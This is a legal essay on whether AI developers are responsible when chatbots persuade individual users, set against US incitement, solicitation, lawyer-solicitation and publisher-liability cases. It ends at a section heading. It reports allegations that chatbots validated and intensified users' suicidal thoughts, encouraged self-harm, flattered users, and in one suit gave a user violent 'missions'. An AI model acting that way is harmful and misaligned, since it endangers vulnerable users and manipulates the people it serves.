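# AI persuasion of individual users and the developer's duty to limit it

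## How the law separates encouraging one person from addressing the public

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer one person at a time, and people consult them about debts, illnesses, quarrels and sometimes plans to hurt someone. A reply can change what the user does. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model and sets its default behaviour, therefore faces a version of an old question about how much a speaker must do to avoid moving someone else to cause harm. In the United States, where most of the lawsuits are, the answer has long depended partly on the speaker's audience.

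Suppose an author publishes a book arguing that people should refuse to pay an unjust tax. The argument goes to anyone who picks up the book, most of whom will do nothing about it, and American courts will almost never let the government punish the author. Now suppose a friend sits down with Maria and urges her not to send the tax payment she owes on Friday. Because the friend is urging a specific person to do a specific act on a specific day, a prosecutor could at least consider charging the friend, even if Maria pays.

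A chatbot both addresses the public and encourages individuals. The developer releases one model to millions of people, much as a publisher prints one book for many readers. But the chatbot responds to Maria's own message, mentions Friday, and addresses her worry about an audit as soon as she raises it. Lawyers and scholars have taken four views of such a reply. It could be protected speech, like the book, or encouragement that should count as the friend's would. It could also be advice that carries an adviser's duties, or the output of a product whose maker is responsible for the design. All four views draw on older law about speech to individuals, which is much less unified than the phrase "one-to-one" suggests.

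### How a chatbot fits its replies to one user

Tailoring means fitting a message to one listener. Everyone who uses a given model gets replies computed from the same parameters, and nearly all of the tailoring comes from text that the service sends to the model with the user's latest message. Most of that text is the conversation so far. The service resends the earlier turns each time, so the reply to message forty can draw on something the user let slip in message three. Many services also add saved memory, which consists of short notes from previous conversations, such as a note that the user has just divorced. An operator, meaning a business that builds its own service on a developer's model, can add standing instructions, usually hidden from users, about what persona to adopt or which subjects to avoid.

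In post-training, the later stages of training, the developer gives the model examples of good replies or rewards it for replies that raters prefer. This forms habits that carry over into every conversation, such as how readily the model agrees, how warm it sounds, and how it responds when someone mentions suicide. Post-training happens before Maria logs in, but it largely determines what the model will do with her details once it has them.

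Persuasion can be tailored to a person in two ways. Profile tailoring uses facts known beforehand, such as age, politics, personality or saved memories. In-conversation adaptation responds turn by turn to what the user has just written. A charity that sends one letter to pensioners and another to students is using profile tailoring, but its letters can't respond to what a reader says. A stranger on a train who talks you out of your objections is adapting in conversation, with no prior knowledge of you. Chatbots can do both, and the older cases treat the two rather differently.

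### Incitement, solicitation and the gap between them

American law on advocating crime starts from the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally on a farm. The reporter's cameraman filmed hooded figures, some with guns, around a burning cross. He also filmed Brandenburg warning that if the government kept suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken." An Ohio court fined Brandenburg $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 statute against advocating crime as a means of political reform.

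In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction and held that a state may not forbid advocacy of lawbreaking unless the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is also "likely to incite or produce such action." Speech that meets both conditions is incitement, but very little speech meets them. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court protected a demonstrator who shouted, while police were clearing a street, that the crowd would take it later, because "later" was too vague. *Brandenburg* also contrasted "mere abstract teaching" that violence is justified with "preparing a group for violent action." Both sides of that contrast involve an audience of several people, and the test developed in cases about rallies, pamphlets and political parties.

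Solicitation, the intentional encouragement of a specific unlawful act, can be punished even if the act is neither imminent nor likely. The leading modern statement on solicitation is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen sold noncitizens a nonexistent route to US citizenship through "adult adoption." He took in nearly $2 million from more than 450 people. One of them, Mana Nailati of Fiji, asked what he should do as his visa ran out. Hansen advised him to stay, because once he was in the program "Immigration cannot touch you." Prosecutors charged Hansen under a federal law against encouraging or inducing a noncitizen to live in the country unlawfully.

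Hansen argued that the law was so broad that it would also cover an op-ed defending undocumented residents, or a minister welcoming them to church. Seven justices disagreed. They read "encourages or induces" in its criminal-law sense, which requires the speaker to intend "to bring about a particular unlawful act." Neither the op-ed writer nor the minister intends that. The majority wrote that speech intended to bring about such an act "has no social value" and gets no protection. Solicitation is complete once the speaker encourages the crime, whether or not the listener acts. Facilitation, also called aiding and abetting, is the related offence of intentionally helping a wrongdoer, and it requires that the wrong take place.

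Hansen's advice to Nailati closely resembles a chatbot exchange, in which a worried person asks what to do and gets an answer about his own case. But the majority didn't rely on the private setting. Hansen never claimed that the First Amendment protected what he had told his clients (it doesn't protect fraud), so the majority didn't have to decide what the one-to-one setting added. At common law, even a newspaper article could amount to solicitation. The offence requires an intention and a definite act. An audience of one makes both easier to prove, but it may make no other legal difference.

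This leaves unclear why encouraging a crime next month is constitutionally worthless when a prosecutor calls it solicitation but protected when a defendant calls it advocacy. Hajdin (2026), in *Freedom of Speech and Criminal Solicitation*, argues that the Court left this question unanswered in 2023 and that the uncertainty could weaken the incitement test. He proposes sorting advocacy by constitutional value. Only encouragement with no recognised value would fall under the solicitation rule, and he would confine that rule to direct, intentional encouragement of a specific unlawful act that is likely to cause harm. Everything with more than minimal value would stay under *Brandenburg*, where he thinks the twentieth-century cases had always put it. His requirements of directness and likely harm do not appear in the 2023 definition.

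Others would draw the line elsewhere. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in a friend-of-the-court brief excerpted on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, warned that the solicitation exception would displace the incitement test unless it covered only highly specific speech. He traced the worry to an 1874 treatise. The American Constitution Society (2025) published an argument that solicitation should require more than pure encouragement, such as assistance, an offer to hire, or a proposal to conspire. The piece attributes the same reading to the majority in *Hansen*, which seems generous because the majority defined solicitation as intentional encouragement and added that words may be enough. A more recent post at The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) calls the doctrine "less than clear" on whether changing the charge should change the constitutional analysis, but says solicitation charges would most likely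 survive.

If a man tells a chatbot late at night that he is thinking of burning his former landlord's van on Saturday, and it replies that the landlord deserves it and he should go ahead, these tests may give different results. Saturday may be too far off for the reply to count as incitement. The reply is specific enough to meet Volokh's test. Hajdin's test might cover it too, because it is direct, specific and quite possibly harmful, but if the man had been debating rent strikes with the chatbot for an hour, someone would have to decide how much political value the exchange had. The American Constitution Society piece would treat the reply as bare encouragement, which falls outside its test, unless the reply also explained how to start the fire. All of these tests still require an intention that the van should burn, and it is hard to say who had one, since nobody at the developer knew the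 man existed.

There is a second obstacle, and in practice it may be the bigger one. McHugh (2026), in *When The AI Says To Kill*, writes of at least a dozen suicides in which people have cited a chatbot as a direct or contributing cause. Suicide is not a crime in the United States. In his brief in the same case, Volokh (2023) argued that the solicitation exception covers only solicitation of crime, and that a law against encouraging suicide would have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. If that's right, the exception doesn't reach the harm that has brought many families to court. (Massachusetts did convict Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for urging her boyfriend to kill himself, but on a different legal theory.)

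### Three meanings of "one-to-one"

Volokh is also the scholar most associated with the phrase "one-to-one speech," but he uses it to discuss a different subject, harassment. Legislatures wrote the early telephone-harassment and stalking laws to stop people from pestering a particular person. In *One-to-One Speech vs. One-to-Many Speech, Criminal Harassment Laws, and “Cyberstalking”*, Volokh (2013) objects to police and judges stretching those laws to cover speech about a person. One of his examples is William Cassidy, who posted some 8,000 messages on Twitter about a Buddhist leader named Alyce Zeoli, including a claim that she was "a demonic force." Federal prosecutors charged him with causing her substantial emotional distress, and a judge dismissed the case on First Amendment grounds.

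Someone who addresses the public may inform or persuade a few people even while offending the rest, but repeatedly telephoning a person who has said "leave me alone" persuades nobody. The government can therefore protect that person while barely limiting debate. This argument depends on the listener being unwilling, and a chatbot user is a very willing listener, who opens the app, types the question and can close the window. The argument would apply to an app that kept sending messages after the user had told it to stop. Otherwise, this version of the distinction between public and one-to-one speech offers little support for stricter chatbot rules.

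In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the indefinite suspension that Ohio's highest court had imposed on Albert Ohralik, a lawyer who solicited two 18-year-olds in person after a car accident. Ohralik heard about the accident and visited the injured driver, Carol McClintock, who was lying in traction in a hospital bed. She wanted to talk to her parents before agreeing to anything. He then went uninvited to see her passenger, Wanda Lou Holbert, on the day she came home from the hospital. Carrying a hidden tape recorder, he told her he had a "little tip" about an insurance policy. Holbert said she didn't really understand what was going on, but he got her to say "O.K." and later insisted that this was a binding agreement. When he returned to the hospital, McClintock signed a contract giving him a third of whatever she recovered.

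The justices reasoned that an advertisement leaves its reader free to act or not, whereas a lawyer at the bedside can press for an answer on the spot, when the listener has no time to compare options or reflect and no friend there to object. The Court described a lawyer as "a professional trained in the art of persuasion," and the listener may be hurt and frightened, and may trust the visitor simply for being a lawyer. Usually there is no witness, so abuse would be hard to prove. For that reason the state could enforce a preventive rule without showing that either young woman had been harmed. The justices also stressed that this was a business proposal, which gets weaker protection than political speech, and that the rules left Ohralik free to tell both women about their legal rights, though not to use that advice to get hired.

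Trust and distress may well carry over to a chatbot. The pressure mostly doesn't, at least not in the same form, since nobody is standing at the bed and the user can take a week to reply. The lack of witnesses doesn't carry over either, because although the conversation is private, the service normally holds a transcript, which is a far better record than Ohralik's tape.

The Court's remarks about people who seek out a lawyer for themselves support arguments both for and against limiting chatbot persuasion. In a footnote, the justices observed that such a person has chosen the lawyer and the time, and has had a chance to talk to family first. Chatbot users also choose the product, but often for a different purpose than the one they end up using it for. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide, had downloaded ChatGPT for help with schoolwork and only later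 turned to it about his depression, McHugh reports, so his original choice was not a choice of confidant.

*Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), decided ten years after Ohralik's case, concerned a lawyer who wanted to write to people facing foreclosure suits. His draft told them that "you may be about to lose your home." He would have picked his readers because of one painful fact about them, which is a pure form of profile tailoring. The Supreme Court nevertheless struck down Kentucky's ban on truthful letters of this kind. Even Justice O'Connor, who would have upheld the ban, accepted that letters differ from visits. In her dissent, which the O'Connor Institute reproduces, she noted that officials could at least in theory screen letters before they are sent, and that in-person solicitation is "inherently more prone to abuse."

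Together, the two lawyer cases suggest that a speaker loses little protection just by knowing something about the listener. Protection weakens when the speaker can respond, press and secure agreement before anyone else can weigh in. By that standard, adapting to a user during a conversation deserves more suspicion than tailoring a message to the user's profile. Chatbots fall between the two cases because their replies are written, like Shapero's letter, but the wording depends on what the user types next. Nobody can screen such replies in advance, so a developer can only test how the model tends to behave.

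"Encouraging one person" covers at least three bodies of law. In harassment cases, the listener has refused the message. In cases about lawyers seeking clients, the listener is under pressure. In criminal solicitation cases, the speaker intends a definite crime. Financial regulation adds another version, since *Lowe v. SEC* separates personal investment advice from a published newsletter. A chatbot reply can be addressed to one person and still involve no refusal, pressure or intended crime.

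### When a mass-market book loses protection

Publishing to everyone is not always legally safe. In 1993 James Perry murdered an eight-year-old disabled boy, the boy's mother and his nurse. The boy's father had hired him, hoping to get a trust fund of nearly $2 million. Perry, who had never killed anyone before, worked from a 130-page book called *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, and by McHugh's account he followed at least 20 of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin Enterprises, for aiding and abetting the murders.

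The trial judge dismissed the case. Perry had bought the book a year before the killings, and nothing in it commanded anyone to kill immediately. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the judge called the book "morally repugnant" but held that it was not incitement. In 1997 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit reversed, treating the book as assistance and asking what the publisher had meant it for. According to IRIS Merlin, a European media law bulletin, the court ruled that freedom of speech does not bar a civil suit against someone whose specific purpose is to assist and encourage crime, even though Paladin had written for a mass audience and nobody in particular.

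Purpose is normally hard to prove in such a case, but Paladin had conceded it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, their edited version of the opinion, Gillman, Graber and Whittington call it surprising that the publisher stipulated that it had intended the book as a training manual for criminals. Paladin presumably hoped to win on the broader point that the First Amendment protected the book regardless of intent. The ruling did not rest entirely on the concession. A passage from the opinion, which Frissell (1997) copied to a mailing list in *RICE v PALADIN ENTERPRISES*, describes the manual as so narrow in subject and presentation "as to be effectively targeted exclusively to criminals." The passage treats that, together with the way Paladin promoted the book, as reasonable grounds for a conclusion against the publisher. No jury decided the point, because Paladin settled for an undisclosed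 sum.

A large audience does not protect a company that means to help criminals, so an operator who set up a chatbot to coach burglars would be in much the same position as Paladin. A general-purpose model is very different from *Hit Man*, because most of what people ask it is lawful and its developer will not concede any intent to help criminals. McHugh rightly stresses that the book, unlike a chatbot, could not adapt itself to Perry. The ability to adapt may make a chatbot more dangerous than a manual, but the court did not base liability on it.

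When speech provides information rather than encouragement, the speaker's liability can depend on who is listening. Volokh's *Crime-Facilitating Speech* lists many published works that criminals might use, from chemistry textbooks to thrillers. The British politician John Stonehouse, for example, got a false passport by a method he had found in *The Day of the Jackal*. Most of these works also have honest readers. Volokh puts speech to particular people whom the speaker knows to be criminals in a separate category, as having virtually no value. The federal statute on bomb-making instructions draws a similar line. Someone who distributes the instructions generally commits the offence only if they intend others to use them criminally, but someone who gives them to a particular person commits it if they know that person intends to do so. In the second case, the prosecution has to prove only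 knowledge, not intent. The listener's identity therefore has a more definite effect here than in the solicitation cases, and this bears directly on a model whose user has just announced a plan.

### Four kinds of responsibility

These cases also involve different kinds of responsibility, and arguments about chatbots often shift between them. Suppose the man in the earlier example does burn the van.

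Criminal liability would mean the state punishing someone for the reply. Prosecutors would have to prove a forbidden act and the required mental state, which for solicitation is intent. Tort liability would mean the landlord suing for the price of the van. The landlord might allege purposeful assistance, as the relatives of Perry's victims did, but negligence is the more common claim. For that claim, the landlord would have to prove that the developer breached a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Negligence does not require intent to cause the fire. The First Amendment still limits what a court can award in a tort suit, which is why Paladin could raise it as a defense.

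A legislature sets a statutory duty in advance and may require a particular precaution whether or not anyone gets hurt. The discipline in *Ohralik* worked similarly, although the rules came from the state's highest court and bound only lawyers. Ethical responsibility, which no court enforces, might require a developer to take more care with users than any law demands. The trial judge's remark about *Hit Man* is a reminder that a lawful publication can still be indefensible. Showing that a reply is protected speech may therefore block a prosecution without settling what a decent company would train its model to do.

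The table takes the ordinary case, in which an adult opens a general-purpose chatbot and asks it about a decision.

| Feature | Where it brings stricter treatment | In an AI conversation | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known listener | Giving bomb-making instructions to someone with a known criminal plan | Plainly has, in part | Each reply goes to one user and draws on that user's words, though usually no person at the developer knows who the user is |
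| Specific act | Solicitation, as in *Hansen* | May have | Some users describe a definite plan, and most do not |
| Intent | Solicitation; aiding and abetting, as in the *Hit Man* case | May have | An operator could build a service for a criminal purpose; a developer rarely intends a particular user's act, and whether a model can intend anything is in dispute |
| Unwillingness | Harassment law, in Volokh's account | Plainly lacks | The user starts the conversation and can leave it |
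| Pressure | In-person selling by lawyers, as in *Ohralik* | May have | Nobody is in the room and the user can wait, but a reply can meet each objection as it comes up |
| Trust | The same rules for lawyers | May have | It depends on the user, on how the operator presents the service, and on how long the two have been talking |

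## The view that a tailored answer is still protected speech

The first of the four views treats a chatbot's reply to Maria about her tax payment much like the book on unjust taxes, however closely the reply fits her situation. On this view, the First Amendment protects the reply, with the same few exceptions that apply to anyone's words, such as incitement, solicitation, fraud and defamation. Tailoring an answer to the person who asked for it is not one of those exceptions. The argument is that users have a right to receive information, that a court regulates speech when it awards damages for words, and that the law presumes adults can weigh what they hear.

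### The user's right to the answer

Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks developers have speech rights in a chatbot's output because they choose the training data and tune the model towards the answers they want. Some object that the output isn't speech because nobody is speaking. Volokh grants that AI programs have no self to express, and he quotes two opinions in which four Supreme Court justices wondered whether moderation decisions that a company leaves to an AI tool deserve the protection that human decisions get. He relies more on the rights of readers than on those of developers. The Supreme Court has protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the sake of the people who receive them. Readers likewise have a constitutional right to read Machiavelli, even though he is dead and has no such rights himself.

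The standard authority is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Post Office withhold communist propaganda until the addressee returned a postcard confirming that he wanted it. Corliss Lamont wanted his copy of *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine, and the Court struck down the requirement, relying on his rights as the addressee. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) asks how Americans could have a right to receive mail from a foreign adversary but not text from a language model.

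Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, that interactivity doesn't change this. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court protected violent video games even though the player takes part in the violence and determines how it ends. Lyons gives the examples of a patient asking about a diagnosis and a tenant asking about her legal rights. Neither wants a general essay. An answer that ignores the patient's symptoms is less useful, so a rule that penalised tailoring would take away much of what people come to a chatbot for. This is probably the best reason for thinking that tailoring alone should not reduce a speaker's protection.

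*Lamont* applies less well to the lawsuits than to a ban. Lamont sued because he wanted the magazine, whereas in a typical chatbot suit the user or the user's family sues over what the model wrote. The listeners who could be harmed by such a suit are the other users, who might get worse answers if the developer had to pay damages.

### Why a damages award counts as regulation

*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) arose after an Alabama jury awarded a public official $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement that contained factual errors. Alabama argued that the First Amendment did not apply to a dispute between private parties. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a state court that applies tort law to punish speech is using the state's power. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) builds on that ruling. Tone, who writes for the Foundation for Individual Rights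 and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, thinks civil suits may end up restricting chatbots more than anything legislatures do. He cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

Tone worries about how developers would respond to broad liability. Unlike a newspaper, a developer can't read every sentence before publishing it, so it would resort to crude restrictions and might block whole subjects. He expects practical topics to go first, such as identifying a cavity, choosing cleaning chemicals or fixing a leaky roof, because people act on those answers.

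Barthold finds the same logic in *Smith v. California* (1959), a case in which Los Angeles had prosecuted a bookseller for possessing an obscene book. The Supreme Court reasoned that a seller who had to answer for every book on his shelves would stock fewer of them, and the public would lose access to legal books. Barthold concludes that when the product is speech, a duty of care amounts to a duty to censor. That goes further than *Smith* does. By his own account, the Court refused to hold the bookseller strictly liable (liable regardless of fault), and a duty to take reasonable precautions is much milder.

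### Mushrooms, a rock song and a television series

In several older cases, courts refused to hold publishers liable, sometimes on very sympathetic facts. In 1988 two people went foraging with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate mushrooms the book described as safe, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, they sued the publisher, claiming that the book was a defective product and that the publisher had been negligent in not checking it. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected both claims. It reasoned that the ideas in a book, unlike its paper and binding, are not a product. It also found that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy, and asked who would dare to write about cutting trees or keeping bees if a reader's injury could lead to a lawsuit. *Winter* is a strong precedent for this view because the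 information was false, the injuries were physical, and people buy a field guide to rely on it.

Two other cases involved deaths by suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS*, the plaintiffs blamed Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution." The California court refused to require performers to restrict their work because it might harm emotionally troubled listeners. In *Watters v. TSR*, Sheila Watters sued the maker of *Dungeons & Dragons* after her son's death. She said he was so absorbed in the game that he could no longer separate fantasy from reality. The Sixth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of her suit, fearing that the only practicable way to keep the game from every mentally fragile player would be to stop selling it.

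A chatbot developer has more options than TSR had. Because the reply already depends on what the user has written, the developer can train a model to discuss suicide with a novelist and still refuse to encourage a user who has just described a plan to die. That weakens but doesn't refute the prediction that liability must put whole subjects off limits, since a model will sometimes mistake the novelist for the person in danger. A California law requires crisis referrals and lets people sue over violations, and Barthold expects it to make chatbots give hotline numbers at odd and annoying moments. He is probably right, though an unwanted hotline number burdens the user much less than a refusal to discuss the subject.

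The older precedent closest to tailoring is a suit against Netflix over *13 Reasons Why*, a series that depicts a teenager's suicide. The family of a girl who had killed herself tried to frame their claims so that the earlier cases would not apply. According to Tone, whose organisation filed a brief on Netflix's side of the speech question, the family said they were suing over the company's failure to warn and its use of individual data to target vulnerable children, not over the show. The alleged targeting is a case of profile tailoring. The court rejected the family's distinction, writing, "Without the content, there would be no claim." It also found that Netflix owed no duty of care, noting that California precedents require a very high degree of foreseeability when the harm is suicide.

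Under the Netflix decision, a company does not lose protection for a work just by using personal data to decide who sees it. But Netflix's algorithm chose from a catalogue, and the girl saw the same episodes as everyone else. The court did not have to consider a series that rewrote its next scene after a viewer mentioned her own despair. The decision is therefore good authority on tailoring by profile but has little bearing on adaptation during a conversation.

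### Adults who are talked into danger

Tone cites *Yania v. Bigan*, a 1959 Pennsylvania case, on what happens when one person pressures another. A coal operator taunted a business visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench on the operator's land, and the visitor drowned. The state's highest court held that the operator owed him no duty. The law presumes that an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties" can accept, discount or reject what he hears. Tone infers that chatbot advice should count, for most purposes, as advice from a stranger. He quotes the law professor Jane Bambauer, who says courts tend to treat generally available speech as "buyer beware" unless the speaker gives some warranty. In Tone's view, everyone now knows that chatbots make things up, and that knowledge can serve as the warning.

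*Yania* matters to this view, despite its age and odd facts, because it is the only one of these older cases in which a speaker worked on a single listener face to face. The ruling is harsh, but its presumption covers only adults with their faculties intact, which leaves out Adam Raine, who was 16, and arguably anyone in the middle of a psychotic episode. Michelle Carter's conviction also shows that courts sometimes hold a speaker responsible for what the listener does.

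Volokh's discussion of defamation poses a difficulty for the "buyer beware" point. He argues that OpenAI cannot advertise ChatGPT's high scores on bar exams and then tell a court that its output is nonsense nobody should believe. He adds that a disclaimer does not protect a company from a libel suit, even when the false statement went to only one user. His examples concern third parties who never saw the disclaimer, so a user who did see it would have a weaker complaint. Still, developers market these products as reliable, which is at least a little like offering a warranty.

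### *Chiles v. Salazar* and private conversation

The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* on 31 March 2026 gave supporters of this view much stronger legal authority. The case concerned talk therapy, which is a private, back-and-forth conversation that aims to change how one particular client thinks or behaves.

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado. According to her complaint, she asks clients about their goals and then chooses methods to suit them. Some clients, including minors, are content with their sexual orientation and want help with family or social problems. Others want to reduce same-sex attraction or feel more at ease with their bodies. A 2019 Colorado law banned licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Counselors who broke the law could face a fine or probation, or lose their licence. It allowed them to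 offer acceptance and support, and to help a person undergoing gender transition. Chiles challenged the law only as it applied to talking, and did not dispute that the state could ban physical techniques such as electric shocks.

The lower courts had ruled for Colorado. They reasoned that therapy is a treatment, so the law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally, and the state needed to show no more than a rational basis for it. Eight justices rejected that reasoning. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that all Chiles does is speak, and that her speech does not become conduct because a state calls it a treatment. He relied partly on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which lawyers, doctors and others wanted to give training and expert advice to groups that the government had listed as terrorist organisations. There, too, the Court had treated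 spoken advice as speech and applied demanding scrutiny. (The government won that case anyway, so demanding scrutiny does not always doom a law.)

Colorado's law also took sides, because it let a counselor help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not help him try to change it. The Court calls this viewpoint discrimination and almost never allows it. The law covered only licensed professionals, but the majority refused to give professional speech less protection. Gorsuch pointed out that in 1952 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. On Colorado's theory, a state in those years could have punished counselors for telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. This is the most persuasive passage in the opinion, and its reasoning applies easily to a government that wants to decide what chatbots may tell people about themselves.

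The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny and did not strike the law down themselves. Still, Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban*, reads the opinion as a strong hint that the law would fail.

The most important part of the decision for chatbots may be that the majority did not reduce protection for therapy, even though therapy is about as tailored as speech gets, the speaker has professional training, and the client may be in distress. A post at Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, objects that the majority and the concurring justices gave no particular weight even to the fact that the clients were children. Colorado also conceded that life coaches and others without a licence could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give, and a chatbot has no licence either. The technology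 trade group NetChoice soon observed that anyone who follows litigation over online speech would recognise Colorado's "conduct, not speech" argument.

### What the ruling left open

Colorado had compared its law to malpractice suits, which also hold professionals responsible for bad advice. The Supreme Court replied that a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury caused by a breach of the duty of care, and that such strict proof requirements can give speech enough protection. Colorado's law required no injury. It also did not let clients consent to unorthodox treatment, though malpractice law sometimes does.

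The majority used malpractice suits as its example of a more acceptable kind of rule and gave no sign of wanting to abolish them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a duty of care over speech is simply censorship. A critic at SCOTUSblog objects that the Court has treated civil liability for speech as a First Amendment violation since *Sullivan*, so malpractice suits make little sense as the remedy. This overstates *Sullivan*, which made libel harder for public officials to prove but left the tort in place. The critic's other objection, that a state limited to malpractice suits can do nothing until someone has been hurt, is harder to answer.

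Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but wrote separately about laws that restrict speech on a subject without favoring a side. Such laws normally face strict scrutiny too, but Kagan noted that the Court has often relaxed that rule where there was no real danger of officials suppressing ideas. She thought the same might well be true in doctors' and counselors' offices, but left the question undecided.

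Applied to chatbots, Kagan's distinction could have the strange result of making flattery easier to regulate than encouragement of suicide. A law that forbids a model to encourage suicide but lets it discourage suicide is on its face a viewpoint rule, so it would need to survive the strictest review. It might, since preventing suicide is about as strong an interest as a state can have. Even Barthold, who dislikes nearly every AI bill he discusses, is "completely open" to a state's meeting that test with a rule against persuading minors to kill themselves. A law against sycophancy could apply whatever the user's opinion, which would make it neutral in Kagan's sense. It might therefore face easier review if courts extended her reasoning beyond health care.

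Justice Jackson dissented alone. She wrote that Chiles "is not speaking in the ether" but treating children under a state licence, and that states have long regulated medical treatment. Under Colorado's law, Chiles could still praise conversion therapy and attack the ban, even in front of patients, but she could not perform the therapy on a minor. Jackson relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), in which the Court let Pennsylvania require doctors to give certain information to women seeking abortions, because the rule affected the doctors' speech only as part of the practice of medicine. She called it "maddeningly circular" to exempt a treatment from regulation because the provider administers it by speaking (reproduced in Ms. Magazine, 2026).

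She also described what such conversations had done to people. Therapists told Mathew Shurka, who went through conversion therapy as a child, that his mother was the source of his sexual orientation and that he should avoid speaking to her. He had barely any contact with her for three years. His story shows why "it was only words" can be a poor description of a private conversation. But Jackson's legal argument depends on the speaker being licensed and the speech being treatment. A general-purpose chatbot has no licence, and most of its conversations are not treatment, so her reasoning would not obviously have let Colorado regulate one even if she had won.

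### When the speaker can see who is listening

The older cases did not address a speaker who knew that a particular listener was fragile. In *McCollum* and *Watters*, the person who died was allegedly fragile, but the record company and the game maker could not tell him apart from their other customers. In *Yania*, the speaker could see whom he was talking to, but the court presumed that the listener was a competent adult. This matters for chatbots because a user may be fragile and may have said so in writing a few messages earlier. The Netflix suit came closest to that situation, but the family relied on inferences from viewing data.

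Tone accepts that his analogies have limits. A psychiatrist has a special relationship with a patient and could be liable for advising that patient to hurt someone. A stranger who hears that you plan to rob a particular bank, coaches you through it and suggests where to hide the money has done more than express an opinion. Tone also mentions a suit in which a father alleges that Google's Gemini model gave his son violent "missions" tied to real companies and real coordinates before the son killed himself. Barthold concedes that some plaintiffs might overcome First Amendment protection by proving that a model affirmatively facilitated a suicide, and that a state could stop chatbots from claiming to hold a professional licence or telling users that they needn't see a doctor.

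Tone accepts these cases but tries to keep them rare. He argues that a developer cannot foresee what one user among millions will do and cannot reasonably be expected to keep track of everything users reveal. He adds that aiding and abetting requires an affirmative act. When families of terrorism victims sued Twitter over terrorists' use of the site, the Supreme Court rejected their claims because they rested mostly on the company's failure to act. Tone is right that no employee can follow all those conversations, but the model has the relevant context, or it couldn't tailor its reply. The Twitter case also differs because Twitter did not write the terrorists' posts, whereas the developer's model writes the reply.

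Volokh describes a narrower kind of responsibility that supporters of broad protection can accept. He thinks that if someone tells a developer its model keeps producing a particular libel, and the developer takes no reasonable steps to stop it, a court could treat the company as knowing about the falsehood the next time it appears. He is writing about harm to reputation rather than injury, but by the same reasoning, a developer that had received repeated reports of its model coaching users towards violence could much less plausibly claim to be surprised. Tone concedes that such warnings could help a plaintiff show foreseeability, but denies that they would be enough to create a duty.

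If the chatbot only encourages the man who wanted to burn his landlord's van, Tone's approach would probably treat the reply as bad advice from a stranger and blame the man who lit the fire. If the chatbot also works out when the street will be empty, its reply begins to resemble coaching a bank robber. The landlord never chose to listen to the chatbot, and he may not see why even the encouragement should be protected.

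## The view that encouragement by a chatbot should count as it would from a person

Supporters of the second view argue that if a person would be liable for saying something to a particular listener, a company whose product says the same thing to that listener should be liable too. If a friend had told the man to go ahead and burn the van, the landlord could at least have asked the police to look into the friend. Supporters don't think it should matter that the words came from a chatbot instead.

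Jay Edelson, the lawyer for Adam Raine's parents, told McHugh that OpenAI's free speech defence is "really weak" because the law already holds people responsible for encouraging a suicide. He describes the chatbot's influence as a kind of coercion, in which it validated what users said and then intensified it until they did things they would not otherwise have done. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has applied the same reasoning to a mass shooting. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

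Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, makes a more careful version of the argument. She told Bloomberg Government (*AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, 2025) that calling a chatbot's output speech doesn't settle whether the Constitution protects it, since the same words may also be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation. She pointed out that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. She claims only that courts now have to work out which existing analogies fit chatbots.

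Volokh replied in the same article that emotional manipulation can't be the test, because most great literature is manipulative. *Romeo and Juliet* makes teenage suicide look romantic, and he would not let a jury decide whether that was unreasonable. This is a good argument against a general duty not to stir people's emotions, but it is less convincing when the speaker is answering someone who has just said that he wants to die.

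Some plaintiffs' lawyers can't easily compare a chatbot's encouragement to a person's. Matthew Bergman represents families suing Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. He argues that the output isn't meant to communicate anyone's thoughts and is "purely a process of statistical correlation." That argument would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the chatbot coerced a child the way a girlfriend might. In the first ruling in these cases, in May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead without deciding whether the output was speech.

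### Why Massachusetts punished Michelle Carter

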